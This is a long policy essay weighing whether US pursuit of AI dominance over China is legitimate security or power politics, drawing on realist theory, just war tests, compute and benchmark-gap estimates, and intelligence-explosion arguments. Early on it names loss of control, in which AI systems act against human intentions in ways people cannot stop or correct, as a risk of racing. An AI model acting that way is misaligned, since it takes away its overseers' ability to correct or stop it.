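# Is maintaining US dominance in AI a legitimate security goal or power politics?

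## What the United States seeks, and what would make it legitimate

Since January 2025, the declared policy of the United States has been to dominate artificial intelligence (AI) worldwide. Its main rival is China, whose companies build the closest competitors to the leading American models. The two countries compete mainly over frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) and compute (the processing power, supplied by advanced chips, used to train and run those models). US officials treat a lead in both as a matter of national security, because models that write software and do research can also find ways into computer networks, contribute to weapons research and speed up military decisions.

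Supporters of the policy describe it as protection against an authoritarian state that might otherwise dominate AI first. Critics see a bid for supremacy that makes war more likely, leaves the winner with power that nobody can check, and rewards haste in building systems that their makers do not fully understand. That haste could lead to loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions in ways people cannot stop or correct. Military power has long raised the same kind of dispute. Powerful states have usually called their fleets and armies defensive, and their neighbours have often disbelieved them. The dispute over AI is harder to settle because US officials have never said very precisely what the country would have if it achieved dominance.

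### The official goal

Three days after returning to office, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The order, published in the Federal Register as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), gives this policy three purposes: human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. Even a complete defence of dominance on security grounds would therefore leave the other two purposes to be argued for separately. The order defines AI, by reference to a federal statute, but doesn't define dominance. Its opening section uses "leadership" instead, as though the two words were interchangeable.

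The order also told officials to write an action plan, which came out in July 2025. CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025) reprints much of it with comments from researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The plan opens by placing the United States in a "race to achieve global dominance" in AI. According to the plan, the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. The plan calls for America to have the most powerful systems and for its allies to build on American technology, with the space race as the model. Trump's preamble, in the passage Harvard Kennedy School quotes, goes further and makes "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative.

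These texts do not quite agree on whether the United States already dominates AI: "sustain" implies that it does, while a race to "achieve" dominance implies that it does not yet. A smaller discrepancy is that the administration's *AI Action Plan* website repeats the plan's sentence about benefits but replaces "military" with "security". The change may be only stylistic, but the two words differ in scope.

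The ambition predates the Trump administration's wording. Sullivan (2022), in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, explained the Biden administration's approach to export controls, the legal limits on selling or supplying chips, chipmaking tools or computing services abroad. Washington had previously used a "sliding scale", under which it was enough to stay a couple of generations ahead of competitors. Sullivan replaced this with a new goal for certain foundational technologies, in which the United States now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". Unlike the earlier goal, this one has no point at which it is met. The speech's examples were advanced logic and memory chips, so the statement was not strictly about AI models. But such chips provide the computing power for AI, and Sullivan listed AI among the technologies in which leadership is a national security imperative.

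Sullivan paired the large lead with diplomacy. The former adviser later summed up the approach on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution as "compete like hell" while managing the competition closely enough to prevent conflict.

The most recent official statement is, in places, the most modest. The White House's *National Security Science & Technology Strategy* (2026), published in August, calls for "clear technological superiority" under the sea and in space but only for "competitive advantage" in military AI and autonomy, though it lists all three under "battlefield dominance". It argues separately for leading in technologies whose consequences are still uncertain, including advanced AI, because a country that leads is less likely to be surprised by a breakthrough elsewhere. It also accepts that in some areas "cooperative mutual restraint" serves the United States better than competing. Its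 examples are biological and chemical weapons and weapons of mass destruction in orbit. They don't include AI, but nothing in the passage excludes it.

The declared goal ranges from avoiding surprise to being unchallengeable, depending on the passage. The government's actions on chips and diplomacy are better evidence of which goal it means, but they are a separate matter.

On September 29, 2026, Trump ordered federal bodies to replace the term "artificial intelligence". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls the occasion the start of "the era of super intelligence", though some agencies still write "AI", as Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. In a federal announcement about schools, "super intelligence" means ordinary AI. Researchers use "superintelligence" much more narrowly, for AI far more capable than humans at nearly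 all intellectual tasks, and that is the sense that matters in arguments about dominance.

### Parity, lead, dominance and decisive strategic advantage

The word "winning" can refer to four different situations. Parity means that neither side has a lead large enough to matter. A lead is how far one country's best AI is ahead of another's, usually measured in months. Dominance is a lead large and lasting enough that others must accept the leader's terms on important matters. A decisive strategic advantage, a term that the philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised in *Superintelligence* (2014), is superiority so great that its holder could overpower all rivals.

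These differ in kind, not just in degree. A lead is a gap between two sets of machines, while dominance is a relation between governments. A country can be ahead for years without anybody having to obey it. The Moon landing, which the Action Plan presents as the victory to repeat, was a lead by these definitions. The United States got there first, but the Soviet Union went on to build space stations and accepted no American terms as a result.

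Months are also a rough measure of a lead, because six months matter much more when models improve quickly. A lead on tests may not be a lead in what armies and companies use. Drexel (2026), in *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI*, observes that Chinese labs tend to trail American ones by only months and at a fraction of the cost. Drexel, a Hudson Institute fellow who is not dovish on China, takes "breakaway" dominance to be the unspoken ambition of many American leaders and thinks neither country is likely to achieve it. One way to achieve it, Drexel says, is a takeoff in which an advanced system improves itself faster than humans could, but even many optimistic researchers have come to doubt that. So a lead of a few months may well be worth having and still be nowhere near enough for hegemony.

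An argument for one of these situations may not support another. If the worry is that China could attack American networks with tools that American defenders have never seen, parity would address much of it, because the defenders would have similar tools. A modest lead would address more of it. If the worry is about who writes the world's technical standards, the United States needs many countries to use its systems, which a lead in raw capability may or may not bring about. If the worry is that a rival will one day hold a decisive strategic advantage, a lead alone would not remove it permanently. The United States would need an agreement that stops everyone from gaining such an advantage, defences that hold against the most advanced systems, or the advantage for itself.

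It is easy to slide from one to another. *America Needs a Comprehensive National Security Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (Mahmood, 2026), written for the America First Policy Institute, has a section headed "AI Dominance Means National Security". It opens with evidence that AI systems have found thousands of vulnerabilities in infrastructure that people had thought secure. This is an excellent reason to want such a system before an adversary has one, but to justify wanting other countries to accept American terms, Mahmood would need a further premise, for instance that an adversary with an equal system would be intolerable however good the defences were.

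In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) grant that an American lead has value at the margin but deny that military AI has a finish line. Because new capabilities keep arriving and knowledge leaks, they argue, the only lasting way to "win" would be to disable the competitor for good: conquer it, destroy its ability to do AI research and keep watch afterwards, or threaten it with annihilation credibly enough that it submits. If that is the plan, they say, officials owe the public an open debate about it. Their list is probably too short, since countries that rent all their computing from American firms might have to accept American terms without anybody threatening to annihilate them. But Arbel and Tokson are right that a country can stay ahead forever only by acting against others to keep them from catching up.

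Some analysts use terms like "supremacy" to mean something more modest. Carchidi and Soliman (2024), in *The Role of the Middle East in the US-China Race*, complained that American policymakers had no explicit idea of "AI supremacy". They defined it as the greatest relative ability of a state to manage the whole chain from basic research through commercial products and defence uses to international politics. A country could meet this definition with a very small lead, so the United States could be supreme with little harm to China. Dominance that is "unquestioned and unchallenged" could not leave China so little affected.

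American dominance would affect allies as well as China. Vivek Chilukuri, a commentator in the CNAS edition, supports extending the American advantage but points to a tension between calling publicly for dominance and asking allies to build on American technology. Foreign governments already worry about depending on US cloud providers and about Washington using that dependence as leverage. A friendly government that hears "dominance" can reasonably wonder whether it will have to accept American terms.

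### Why "security or power?" is a hard question

It is hard to judge US policy on AI by asking whether the country wants safety or power over others, because the word "security" can cover both aims. In the 1952 article *"National Security" as an Ambiguous Symbol*, the international relations scholar Arnold Wolfers defined security in the objective sense as the absence of threats to values a country has already acquired, and in the subjective sense as the absence of fear that someone will attack those values. A country's acquired values can include its territory and the lives of its people, but also its markets, its prestige and its habit of being first. Defending any of these counts as defending security under this definition, so the word can lend an attractive name to nearly any policy its user already favours. Wolfers added that no country has complete security, that countries differ in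 how much they want, and that past some point the effort to get more can backfire.

The National Security Strategy of December 2025, for example, lists among its "core, vital interests" that US technology and standards, particularly in AI, biotechnology and quantum computing, "drive the world forward", according to MeriTalk, a news outlet on government technology. Taken literally, this means that a French ministry damages a vital American interest when it chooses a French model over an American one. Few people in Paris would call that a threat to anyone's security. Some appeals to security are honest, but the label can be applied to anything, so it can't show which ones are.

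Realism makes the contrast even harder to draw. Realists explain world politics by competition among states, and they disagree about how much power states should want. John Mearsheimer's *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), the main statement of offensive realism, starts from five assumptions: no authority stands above states; great powers always have some ability to hurt each other; no state can be certain what another intends; each state wants above all to survive; and each thinks reasonably well about how to do so. Mearsheimer concludes that a great power should try to gain power over its rivals whenever the benefits outweigh the drawbacks, because the strongest state is the safest and no state can know how much power it will need in ten or twenty years. On this view, security and power are a false choice, because a state that succeeds in its search for security becomes dominant.

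Mearsheimer thinks it is practically impossible for a state to dominate the whole world, largely because armies have trouble crossing oceans to conquer other great powers. He allows one exception, clear nuclear superiority, which would let a state devastate its rivals without fearing retaliation. Anyone who expects AI to yield a decisive strategic advantage is in effect proposing a second exception. An offensive realist who shares that expectation should favor the most ambitious version of the American goal.

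Kenneth Waltz, whose *Theory of International Politics* (1979) is the classic text behind defensive realism, accepted much the same picture of a world without a ruler and drew nearly opposite advice from it. States want first to keep their position. Power is a means to that, and a state can have too much of it as well as too little, since weakness tempts attackers while great strength drives others to arm and to combine. States that are free to choose tend to join the weaker side, because the stronger side is the one that threatens them. A country that pushes on towards dominance may therefore end up less safe than one that stops at enough, and this is so even if its intentions are entirely peaceful. (The general name for the problem is the security dilemma: what one state does to be safe makes another less safe, so that it responds in kind.)

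The White House strategy of 2026 partly echoes Waltz when it warns against contests in which an adversary can counter American moves with less effort, so that the United States spends without becoming safer. The phrase "unquestioned and unchallenged" is closer to Mearsheimer. Neither theory supplies the facts needed to decide which gives better advice about AI. Mearsheimer's advice looks stronger if a leader can pull away faster than others can copy it or combine against it, while Waltz's looks stronger if followers catch up within months or might attack while they still can.

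Power politics is more usefully defined as the pursuit of power over other states as an end, or without limits set by their legitimate claims. If it meant only wanting power, every state would be guilty of it. The limits matter most in this definition. A government that acts out of fear and has no desire for empire still practises power politics if no obligation to others would ever make it stop. Limits are also easier to investigate than motives, because outsiders can at least partly see what a government would settle for, while they cannot observe its motives and officials may be wrong about their own.

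### Five tests

Philosophers have worked out limits of this kind mainly for war. According to just war theory a state may fight only for a just cause, as a last resort and without doing harm out of proportion to the good, among other conditions. Michael Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) takes up two situations that resemble the AI contest fairly closely: a state goes to war because the balance of power is turning against it, and a state strikes first because it expects an attack. Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane asked who gets to check such a state's claims, in *The Preventive Use of Force* (2004), and what gives any body a right to make rules for others, in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006). None of these works is about AI. Adapted to it, they yield five tests for a state that seeks an advantage:

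1. Threat: does it face a real and grave danger that it can name?
2. Necessity: would less than dominance meet the danger?
3. Proportionality: are the harms and risks, counted for everybody, in proportion to the danger averted?
4. Reciprocity: could the rival claim the same right for the same reason?
5. Accountability: can the people whom the advantage affects demand reasons, check them and object?

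There is good reason not to apply the tests from the ethics of war at full strength to a mere lead in AI. Building a better model than somebody else is not an attack, and companies that are overtaken by competitors have no grievance. This reasoning is much weaker when the aim is dominance, since others would then have to accept terms they had no part in writing. The demands should therefore grow with what the aim takes away from others. A country that only does faster research needs little justification, while one that sets out to keep others down needs nearly as much as one that uses force.

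Walzer's discussion of anticipation supplies the content of the threat test. He holds that a first strike requires a manifest intent to injure, active preparation that makes the intent a positive danger, and circumstances in which waiting would greatly increase the risk. A neighbour's growing power is not enough by itself. By this standard, someone who invokes China to justify dominance would have to point to what China intends and is preparing, not just to higher scores for Chinese models. The 2026 strategy gives the wish to avoid surprise as a reason to lead, but that wish does not depend on anyone's hostile intention. It is a good reason for research and vigilance but a poor one for making others accept terms. Loss of control is also a grave danger, but it does not come from a rival's intentions, so whether being ahead helps against it needs a separate argument.

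Realists like Mearsheimer reject Walzer's version of this test. They argue that intentions are hidden and can change with the next leader, so a prudent state looks at capabilities. They have a point, especially about AI, because a data centre that trains a cyberweapon looks like one that trains a chatbot, whereas a fleet preparing for war looks different from ordinary shipping. A government that waits for manifest intent might wait too long. But if capability alone is the standard, the United States also counts as a threat to China.

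The necessity test is a milder version of last resort. It requires comparing dominance with alternatives that might also work, such as parity, a limited lead, better defences or an agreement with the rival. Washington's old sliding scale, whatever its other faults, resembled this test because someone had decided how large a lead was enough. Defensive realists accept the test on grounds of prudence, as Waltz's advice implies. Offensive realists deny that a state can know how much power is enough, but even they apply a similar test to particular cases. In September 2002, Mearsheimer and Waltz both signed a newspaper advertisement opposing an invasion of Iraq on the grounds that war was not in the American national interest and that deterrence would be enough.

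Walzer's treatment of the balance of power bears on proportionality. Eighteenth-century writers worried about the growing power of France argued for preventive war on the grounds that a balance of power protects everyone's liberty and is worth some sacrifice to defend, and that fighting before the balance tips does less damage than fighting later. Both claims can be true in a given case. Walzer answers that we must count the effects of everybody accepting the argument, because if every state went to war whenever the balance shifted, there would be countless wars that achieved little. Similarly, the harm done by an American drive for dominance includes what other states do once they adopt the principle behind it, and any extra risk of war or loss of control that falls on people outside both countries. A realist also weighs the consequences, but only for one nation. All these estimates are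 rough, which tempts people on every side to assign the greatest harm to whatever they already feared.

Reciprocity assumes, as Walzer does in his account of aggression, that states have the same rights against each other whatever their size. In practice, officials in Washington do not grant reciprocity, since they treat Beijing's pursuit of technological leadership as a threat while pursuing it themselves. Sullivan presented a competitor "determined to overtake U.S. technological leadership" as a reason for alarm, and the White House's 2026 strategy lists efforts to contest American leadership among the challenges the country faces.

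That may still be defensible. Two states cannot both dominate, so they could not both exercise a right to dominance at once. But a principle can be general without treating everyone alike. The principle that a state may hold such power if its own institutions reliably restrain it is open to any state that qualifies, just as anyone who passes the driving test may drive. Reciprocity excludes a condition that amounts to being the United States, or one that lets the claimant judge whether it qualifies. Mearsheimer would say that we should expect China to want exactly what the United States wants, and that this implies nothing about what either ought to do.

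Buchanan and Keohane address the problem of states judging their own conduct. Writing about preventive force, which is military action against a harm that is neither under way nor imminent, they reject both banning it outright and leaving it to each state's judgment. They propose that a state present its evidence to others before acting. Afterwards, an impartial body would investigate whether the evidence was sound, and a state found to have been wrong or dishonest would be penalized. A government that expects this has a reason not to exaggerate. In a later article, they argue that institutions such as the World Trade Organization have a right to rule only if they respect basic human rights at least minimally, do better than the feasible alternatives, and keep to their own procedures and purposes. Outsiders must also have access to the information they need to contest what these institutions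 do.

The standard for rulers applies in full to a dominant country, because it in effect rules others on any matter where they have to accept its terms. It hardly applies to a country with a modest lead, which rules nobody. Some philosophers, who hold the ideal of non-domination, would go further and object to unchecked power even if the holder never uses it. Realists of both schools reject accountability more flatly than any other test, on the grounds that a great power has nobody to answer to when no court can make it appear. Their objection shows that accountability will be hard to get, but the people who live under a power may still have a claim to it.

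### A six-month lead and a permanent one

A hypothetical state, Arden, has a new AI model that can find serious flaws in the software that runs power grids, hospitals and banks. A hostile neighbour has broken into Arden's networks before and will have an equally good model in about six months. Arden's engineers need five months to repair the worst flaws. Arden wants to keep its six-month lead until the repairs are finished.

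The danger that attackers will exploit software flaws is real. Parity in AI would probably not be enough to prevent it, because attackers and defenders would find the same flaws at the same time, and an attacker needs only one while the defender has to fix them all. A US lead would do little harm to other countries in this respect and may even help them, since much of this software is used everywhere and public fixes would also protect hospitals in other countries.

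Reciprocity is hard to apply here because two states cannot each be six months ahead of the other. Both can, however, claim time to repair flaws before an attack. Arden can respect its neighbour's claim by publishing its repairs, or by warning the neighbour about flaws in systems they both use. If it keeps the findings to itself, it fails the test of reciprocity. Arden could also use its list of flaws to plan attacks. For five months it could attack as easily as it could patch, and the neighbour cannot see which it is doing. Arden could make itself accountable by committing to a schedule for disclosing flaws and letting outside experts confirm that it keeps to it. It would lose some chances to spy, but its assurances would be more credible.

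A second state, Brecia, faces the same neighbour and has the same model, but it wants a permanent lead so that it can dictate terms. The danger it faces is as real as Arden's, so it passes that test. But it can repair its networks without dictating anything, so to satisfy necessity it has to argue that no rival can ever be allowed to catch up, however that rival behaves and whatever it offers. The harm to others has no end date, and a neighbour that expects to be shut out for good has every reason to act before that happens. Brecia and its neighbour cannot both have such a lead, and Brecia has no equivalent of publishing the repairs to make up for that. Brecia may reply that its terms would be good ones, such as a worldwide ban on engineered plagues. Perhaps they would be, but it would still be ruling people who cannot question it or remove it, and if trusting it proved a mistake, its permanent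 lead would leave them without the usual way to correct it. A convinced offensive realist would still choose Brecia's policy, and would think Arden foolish for letting its lead close on schedule.

Arden's case becomes hard to judge in the seventh month, when a new model finds new flaws. The argument for a six-month lead is then as good as it was the first time, and it will be as good again in the thirteenth month. Arden could honestly renew its claim every time and end up with a permanent lead like Brecia's, without anyone having argued for one. Whether its claim is still as legitimate as it was at the start depends on whether Arden would give up the lead if the repairs were finished early or the neighbour offered inspections that made the lead unnecessary, and on whether anybody outside Arden could find out whether it would.

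## How a lead in AI becomes power over other states

Arden's six months mattered because its model could do one particular thing to one kind of software. The case for American dominance depends on more steps. More chips have to produce better models. Companies and ministries have to use those models, and that use has to make the country richer and its armed forces and cyber units stronger. That strength then has to get other governments to accept terms they would otherwise refuse. Any of these steps can fail even if the earlier ones succeed.

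In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States can't simply stop developing AI while China continues, but complains that people who invoke a Chinese lead rarely say what China would lead in. A country can be ahead in benchmark scores, cyber defence, robotics, manufacturing or technical education without being ahead in all of them. For Bauschard, a lead matters only if it "changes what one side can do to the other".

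### Compute

More chips let a lab train larger models, run more experiments and serve more customers. The American advantage is largest in this computing power. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, compiled data on about 500 large AI computing systems and found that in March 2025 the United States had about 75% of their total performance and China 15%. They estimate that their data cover only 10–20% of world capacity, and they note that a machine's location doesn't show who uses it, since companies rent computing remotely.

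The more dramatic figures come from Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper by the American company that makes the Claude models. It cites an analysis of company roadmaps according to which Huawei, China's leading AI chipmaker, will produce 4% of Nvidia's aggregate computing power in 2026 and 2% in 2027. That is 25 to one, then 50 to one. But these figures compare one year's output of two companies, not what two countries have to work with. Chinese labs also use American chips that they have bought, smuggled or rented abroad. The paper's estimate for whole countries is an 11-fold American advantage, and even that assumes that Washington tightens its controls. Anthropic competes with Chinese labs and is lobbying for those tighter controls, so it has an interest in showing that they work. Still, figures from elsewhere point the same way. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*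 (2026), Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese labs MiniMax and Zhipu together. (Epoch is a research group with no models to sell, though OpenAI has paid for one of its benchmarks.)

Chip controls may not preserve a US lead if Chinese companies can evade them. Anthropic recounts that US prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China, and that Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly trained flagship models on American chips rented in Southeast Asian data centres. Washington restricted such rentals in November 2026. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that the Chinese lab Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to 12 or more if it loses all overseas computing.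 Even if each new Moonshot model were as close to the frontier at launch as before, a 12-month interval would add three months to the company's average lag and six months to its lag just before each release.

### The gap between models in late 2026

So far the advantage in chips has produced a much smaller advantage in models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), which tests models for the US Department of Commerce, estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier in spring 2026. CAISI used test results to estimate both the difficulty of each task and the ability of each model. DeepSeek V4 Pro's estimated ability matched that of GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

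The same model looked only about two months behind on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own report. CAISI's figure is more credible because CAISI fixed its tests before seeing the results and included some that developers could not have trained on. CAISI belongs to the department that administers US export controls, but it isn't obvious which result that department would prefer, because a wide gap would suggest that the controls work and a narrow one would suggest that the country needs more of them.

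Other estimates of the lag are similar. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with a range of four to 14. It also found that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, lagged closed models by an average of four months from January 2026. The best open-weight models are mostly Chinese. The British government's AI Security Institute tested two Chinese models and found them four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, 2026).

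Then in July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat the best public American models at one kind of coding. Only two models, both American, scored higher on the general index of the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, concluded that China had caught up, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S. to couple of weeks*. Bloomberg Intelligence, which sells analysis to investors, had already put the gap at 6% for June, down from 9% in May, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October, the state-owned China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave a figure of about 3%.

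American and British government testers got a very different result for the same model. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a test of whether models could turn 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser into working attacks. Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best American models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. In a simulated break-in to a company network, Kimi K3 averaged 17 of 32 steps and the best American models averaged 28.5. The testers call these results preliminary, and they had switched off the American models' safeguards.

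Both findings about Kimi K3 can be right, because a model can be weeks behind on general tasks and much further behind on hacking. Average percentage scores also obscure much of the gap, because models score similarly on easy tests. In CAISI's spring tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 97% on one mathematics competition against 100% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but 32% against 71% on hacking challenges. Comparisons of public models also omit those that labs haven't released publicly. Anthropic, for instance, gave its Mythos Preview model only to selected partners in April.

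A fair estimate of the US lead in AI in late 2026 is about four to eight months, though it is probably shorter in everyday coding and longer in offensive cyber work. Anthropic would like the United States to have a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028.

### Distillation and theft

Chinese labs have stayed this close with perhaps a tenth of the compute because they have talented researchers and efficient designs, and because they use distillation. In distillation, a lab sends a stronger model an enormous number of questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. This lets the lab skip much of the expensive trial and error that went into the stronger model. Anthropic accuses Chinese labs of opening thousands of fraudulent accounts to do this and calls it industrial espionage. Anthropic is the aggrieved party, but the paper also quotes a former ByteDance researcher who described distillation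 as a shortcut that spares Chinese labs the cost of building their own data.

Distillation is better for catching up than for overtaking, since the follower needs a stronger model to learn from. It also takes a fair amount of compute. In November 2026, after OpenAI and Anthropic tightened their defences and Washington restricted foreign data centres, the Chinese lab Z.AI delayed its flagship GLM-5.5, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026). The delay suggests that this dependence on stronger models and compute is real, but because both measures came at about the same time, it's unclear how much of the delay was due to the limits on distillation.

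A leading lab could stop distillation almost completely by not selling its best model, but it would lose the revenue that pays for the next one, and foreign customers would buy from other suppliers. Withholding the model also wouldn't protect it from theft. A spy who copies the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) gets the whole model at once, although the spy's government still needs chips to run it at scale.

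### What a lead in months amounts to

If capability doubles every *d* months, a country that is *L* months ahead has 2^(L/d) times the capability of its rival. A 12-month lead gives it 8 times its rival's capability if capability doubles every four months, but only 2 times if it doubles every 12.

| Lead (L) | d = 4 months | d = 8 months | d = 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
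| 8 months | 4 | 2 | 1.6 |
| 12 months | 8 | 2.8 | 2 |
| 24 months | 64 | 8 | 4 |

The best real estimates of the doubling time *d* come from cyber work. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months (*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, 2026). It revised this to 4.7 months in February 2026, and two later models exceeded both trends. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, the Chinese lag of four to seven months means that American models could handle cyber tasks roughly 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as Chinese models could.

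Such a number depends on the scale used, so it isn't a stable ratio of capability, let alone of power. Epoch AI's general index has been rising in a straight line, by 14 points a year, so scores on that scale don't double at regular intervals. On CAISI's scale, GPT-5.5 had more than 12 times DeepSeek V4 Pro's odds of solving a given task. Yet on a task that the Chinese model had an even chance of solving, those odds give the American model a 93% chance, which is less than twice as high.

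Power also depends on how well the other side can defend itself. If a power station's operators have patched its software so well that neither of two models can break in, it doesn't matter that one model is three times as capable as the other. If the better model can just break in and the other just can't, a very small difference in capability may be enough to cut off the electricity. A government can't tell from the ratio of the models' capabilities which of these situations it is in.

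### Adoption

A model adds nothing to national strength until people use it, and the American position is weaker in adoption. Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's policy chief under President Biden, put the United States months ahead in models and years ahead in chips on a Carnegie Endowment podcast (Chivvis and Kahl 2025, *Peril and Promise in the U.S.-China AI Race*). He thought that almost everywhere else the race was a lot closer or China was winning. China installed about 300,000 industrial robots in 2024, more than the rest of the world combined, while the United States installed about 35,000. Kahl could imagine a future in which America supplies most of the world's AI services and China is much better at turning AI into goods.

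Faster adoption can easily outweigh a few months' lead. If one country gets a new model today and needs five years to work it into its economy, while another gets an equal model six months later and needs four years, the second country finishes half a year earlier.

Chinese models also spread abroad because they are cheap and open. On cyber tasks that both models solved reliably, AISI paid about $12.50 per task for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 28 cents for DeepSeek V4 Pro. *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission on China, describes a cycle in which wide use leads to improvements, which lead to wider use. By March 2026, developers had built more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Anthropic replies that businesses still use open Chinese models less than closed frontier ones and that Chinese labs have begun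 to keep their best models to themselves. But it concedes that China could make up for weaker models by adopting them faster and selling them more cheaply.

### Cyber, military and economic strength

The strongest evidence that better models give a country real strength concerns cyber operations. According to Anthropic, the makers of Firefox fixed more security flaws in one month with access to Mythos Preview than in all of 2025. A government that found those flaws first could have used them to break into computers, but only until Firefox's makers fixed them. The simulated networks in the government tests had no defenders watching them, so success there is weak evidence that a model could break into well-guarded systems. The ability is also spreading. Only a few American models had completed the whole simulated break-in before Kimi K3 did so in one of ten attempts.

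Military strength depends much more on things other than software. Anthropic argues that a government could field a new capability, such as better coordination of drone swarms, within weeks. That may be true of an update to existing drones, but as Bauschard points out, somebody still has to mine the minerals, make the motors, train the units and ship everything to the front. China is strong in these areas, and Anthropic lists abundant, cheap energy among China's advantages. In a long war, a million drones with a somewhat worse targeting model might well beat fifty thousand with a better one.

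A lead in AI probably takes longest to become economic strength. If a model invents a drug, a company still has to run clinical trials and build a factory. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites sceptics who argue that even brilliant ideas have to pass through procurement and production before they change anything. If this takes years, a rival a few months behind will have a similar model long before the leader's economy has pulled ahead.

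### Bargaining power

A country with better AI can influence others by threatening them, withholding something they need, or being a more attractive partner. In its paper, Anthropic predicts that a commanding lead would deter aggression, draw allies into a coalition that sets the rules, and give the US leverage over China on AI governance and trade. The paper gives no example of this having already happened.

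Withholding AI works only if customers can't get it elsewhere. A government that can download a Chinese model eight months behind the frontier will make some concessions to avoid that lag, but it probably won't give up control of its foreign policy. Nor does using the Chinese model make it dependent on Beijing in the same way, because nobody can switch off a model that it runs on its own machines, although Chinese data centres and maintenance contracts could create such dependence. The United States has much more leverage over chips, since good substitutes are scarce, but it shares some of that leverage with governments that may not share its aims. The most advanced chips depend on factories in Taiwan, memory from South Korea and machines from the Netherlands.

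China can also withhold goods that the United States needs. In October 2025, when the United States led in both AI models and chips, China announced sweeping controls on exports of rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets, motors and weapons. Despite its lead, Washington could not dictate the terms of a settlement. Within weeks the two governments agreed to suspend those controls for a year, along with some American measures, including a new export-control rule.

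### How a small lead could become decisive

The arguments so far depend on AI improving at a fairly steady pace. The strongest claims for a lead rely instead on the takeoff that Drexel mentions, also called an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do most of the AI research and each generation speeds up the development of the next. Rendall and colleagues think the heavy use of AI coding agents in AI engineering may be an early stage of it. Better algorithms could come first, since they require no new factories, followed by better chips and then automated production of more chips.

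The formula shows why a small lead would matter so much. For example, two countries might be on the same path, six months apart, with the first doubling of capability taking 12 months and each later one taking half as long as the one before. When the leader completes its first doubling, it is ahead by a factor of 1.4. Less than a year later, it completes its sixth and is ahead by a factor of about 17. The countries are still six months apart, but the gap in capability has grown because the doubling time, *d*, has shortened.

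In this example the doublings would become infinitely fast after two years, which can't happen. Something has to slow them down, such as a shortage of chips or electricity, experiments that take a fixed time to run, or ideas that become harder to find. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2025), argues from such limits that this kind of growth is unlikely to last long enough to matter. Those who expect an explosion reply that even a few years of it would be enough. Who is right depends on whether each improvement in AI makes the next one easier by more than running out of easy ideas makes it harder, and nobody has measured that well.

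Even a real intelligence explosion would, by itself, give the leader only a temporary advantage. A rival that stays six months behind on the same path would still reach the same capabilities. To gain a decisive strategic advantage, the leader would have to use its lead to disable the rival's programme, build defences that later arrivals can't overcome or seize resources that they will need. Espionage could end the lead early, and a rival that sees the leader pulling ahead may try to strike first.

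A country could also gain power over others without attacking them, by outgrowing them economically. Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought examined this in *Could One Country Outgrow the Rest of the World?* (2025). When two economies grow at the same steady rate, the larger one's share never changes. But if AI and robots do the research and build the factories that make more robots, an economy may grow faster as it gets larger. Suppose one economy starts twice as large as another and grows at 20% a year while the smaller grows at 10%, with both rates rising in proportion to output. After four years, the larger economy would be six times the size of the smaller.

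For this to happen, the smaller economy must be unable to copy or buy what makes the larger one grow, and the larger one must not depend on foreign suppliers who could cut it off. It is also unclear which country counts as larger. The United States has more chips, but China has more factories and robots, and growth of this kind needs all three. Even if an American lead in models started this growth, China might be better placed to complete it.

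### Nuclear deterrence

Even with far better AI and a far larger economy, the United States could not overpower China without preventing it from retaliating with nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues describe the worry that advanced AI might find submarines and mobile missile launchers so that a first strike could destroy them, or make possible a missile defence that stops every incoming missile.

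The political scientist James Fearon reportedly argues that countermeasures could thwart attempts to use AI to destroy a rival's nuclear weapons, and that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. A defender can build decoys, move its launchers more often or add warheads, all of which are fairly cheap and don't need the best AI. The attacker has to destroy almost every warhead, because a strike that destroyed 99% of 600 warheads would leave six, enough to kill millions of people. The attacker would also have to trust a system that it could never test under real conditions.

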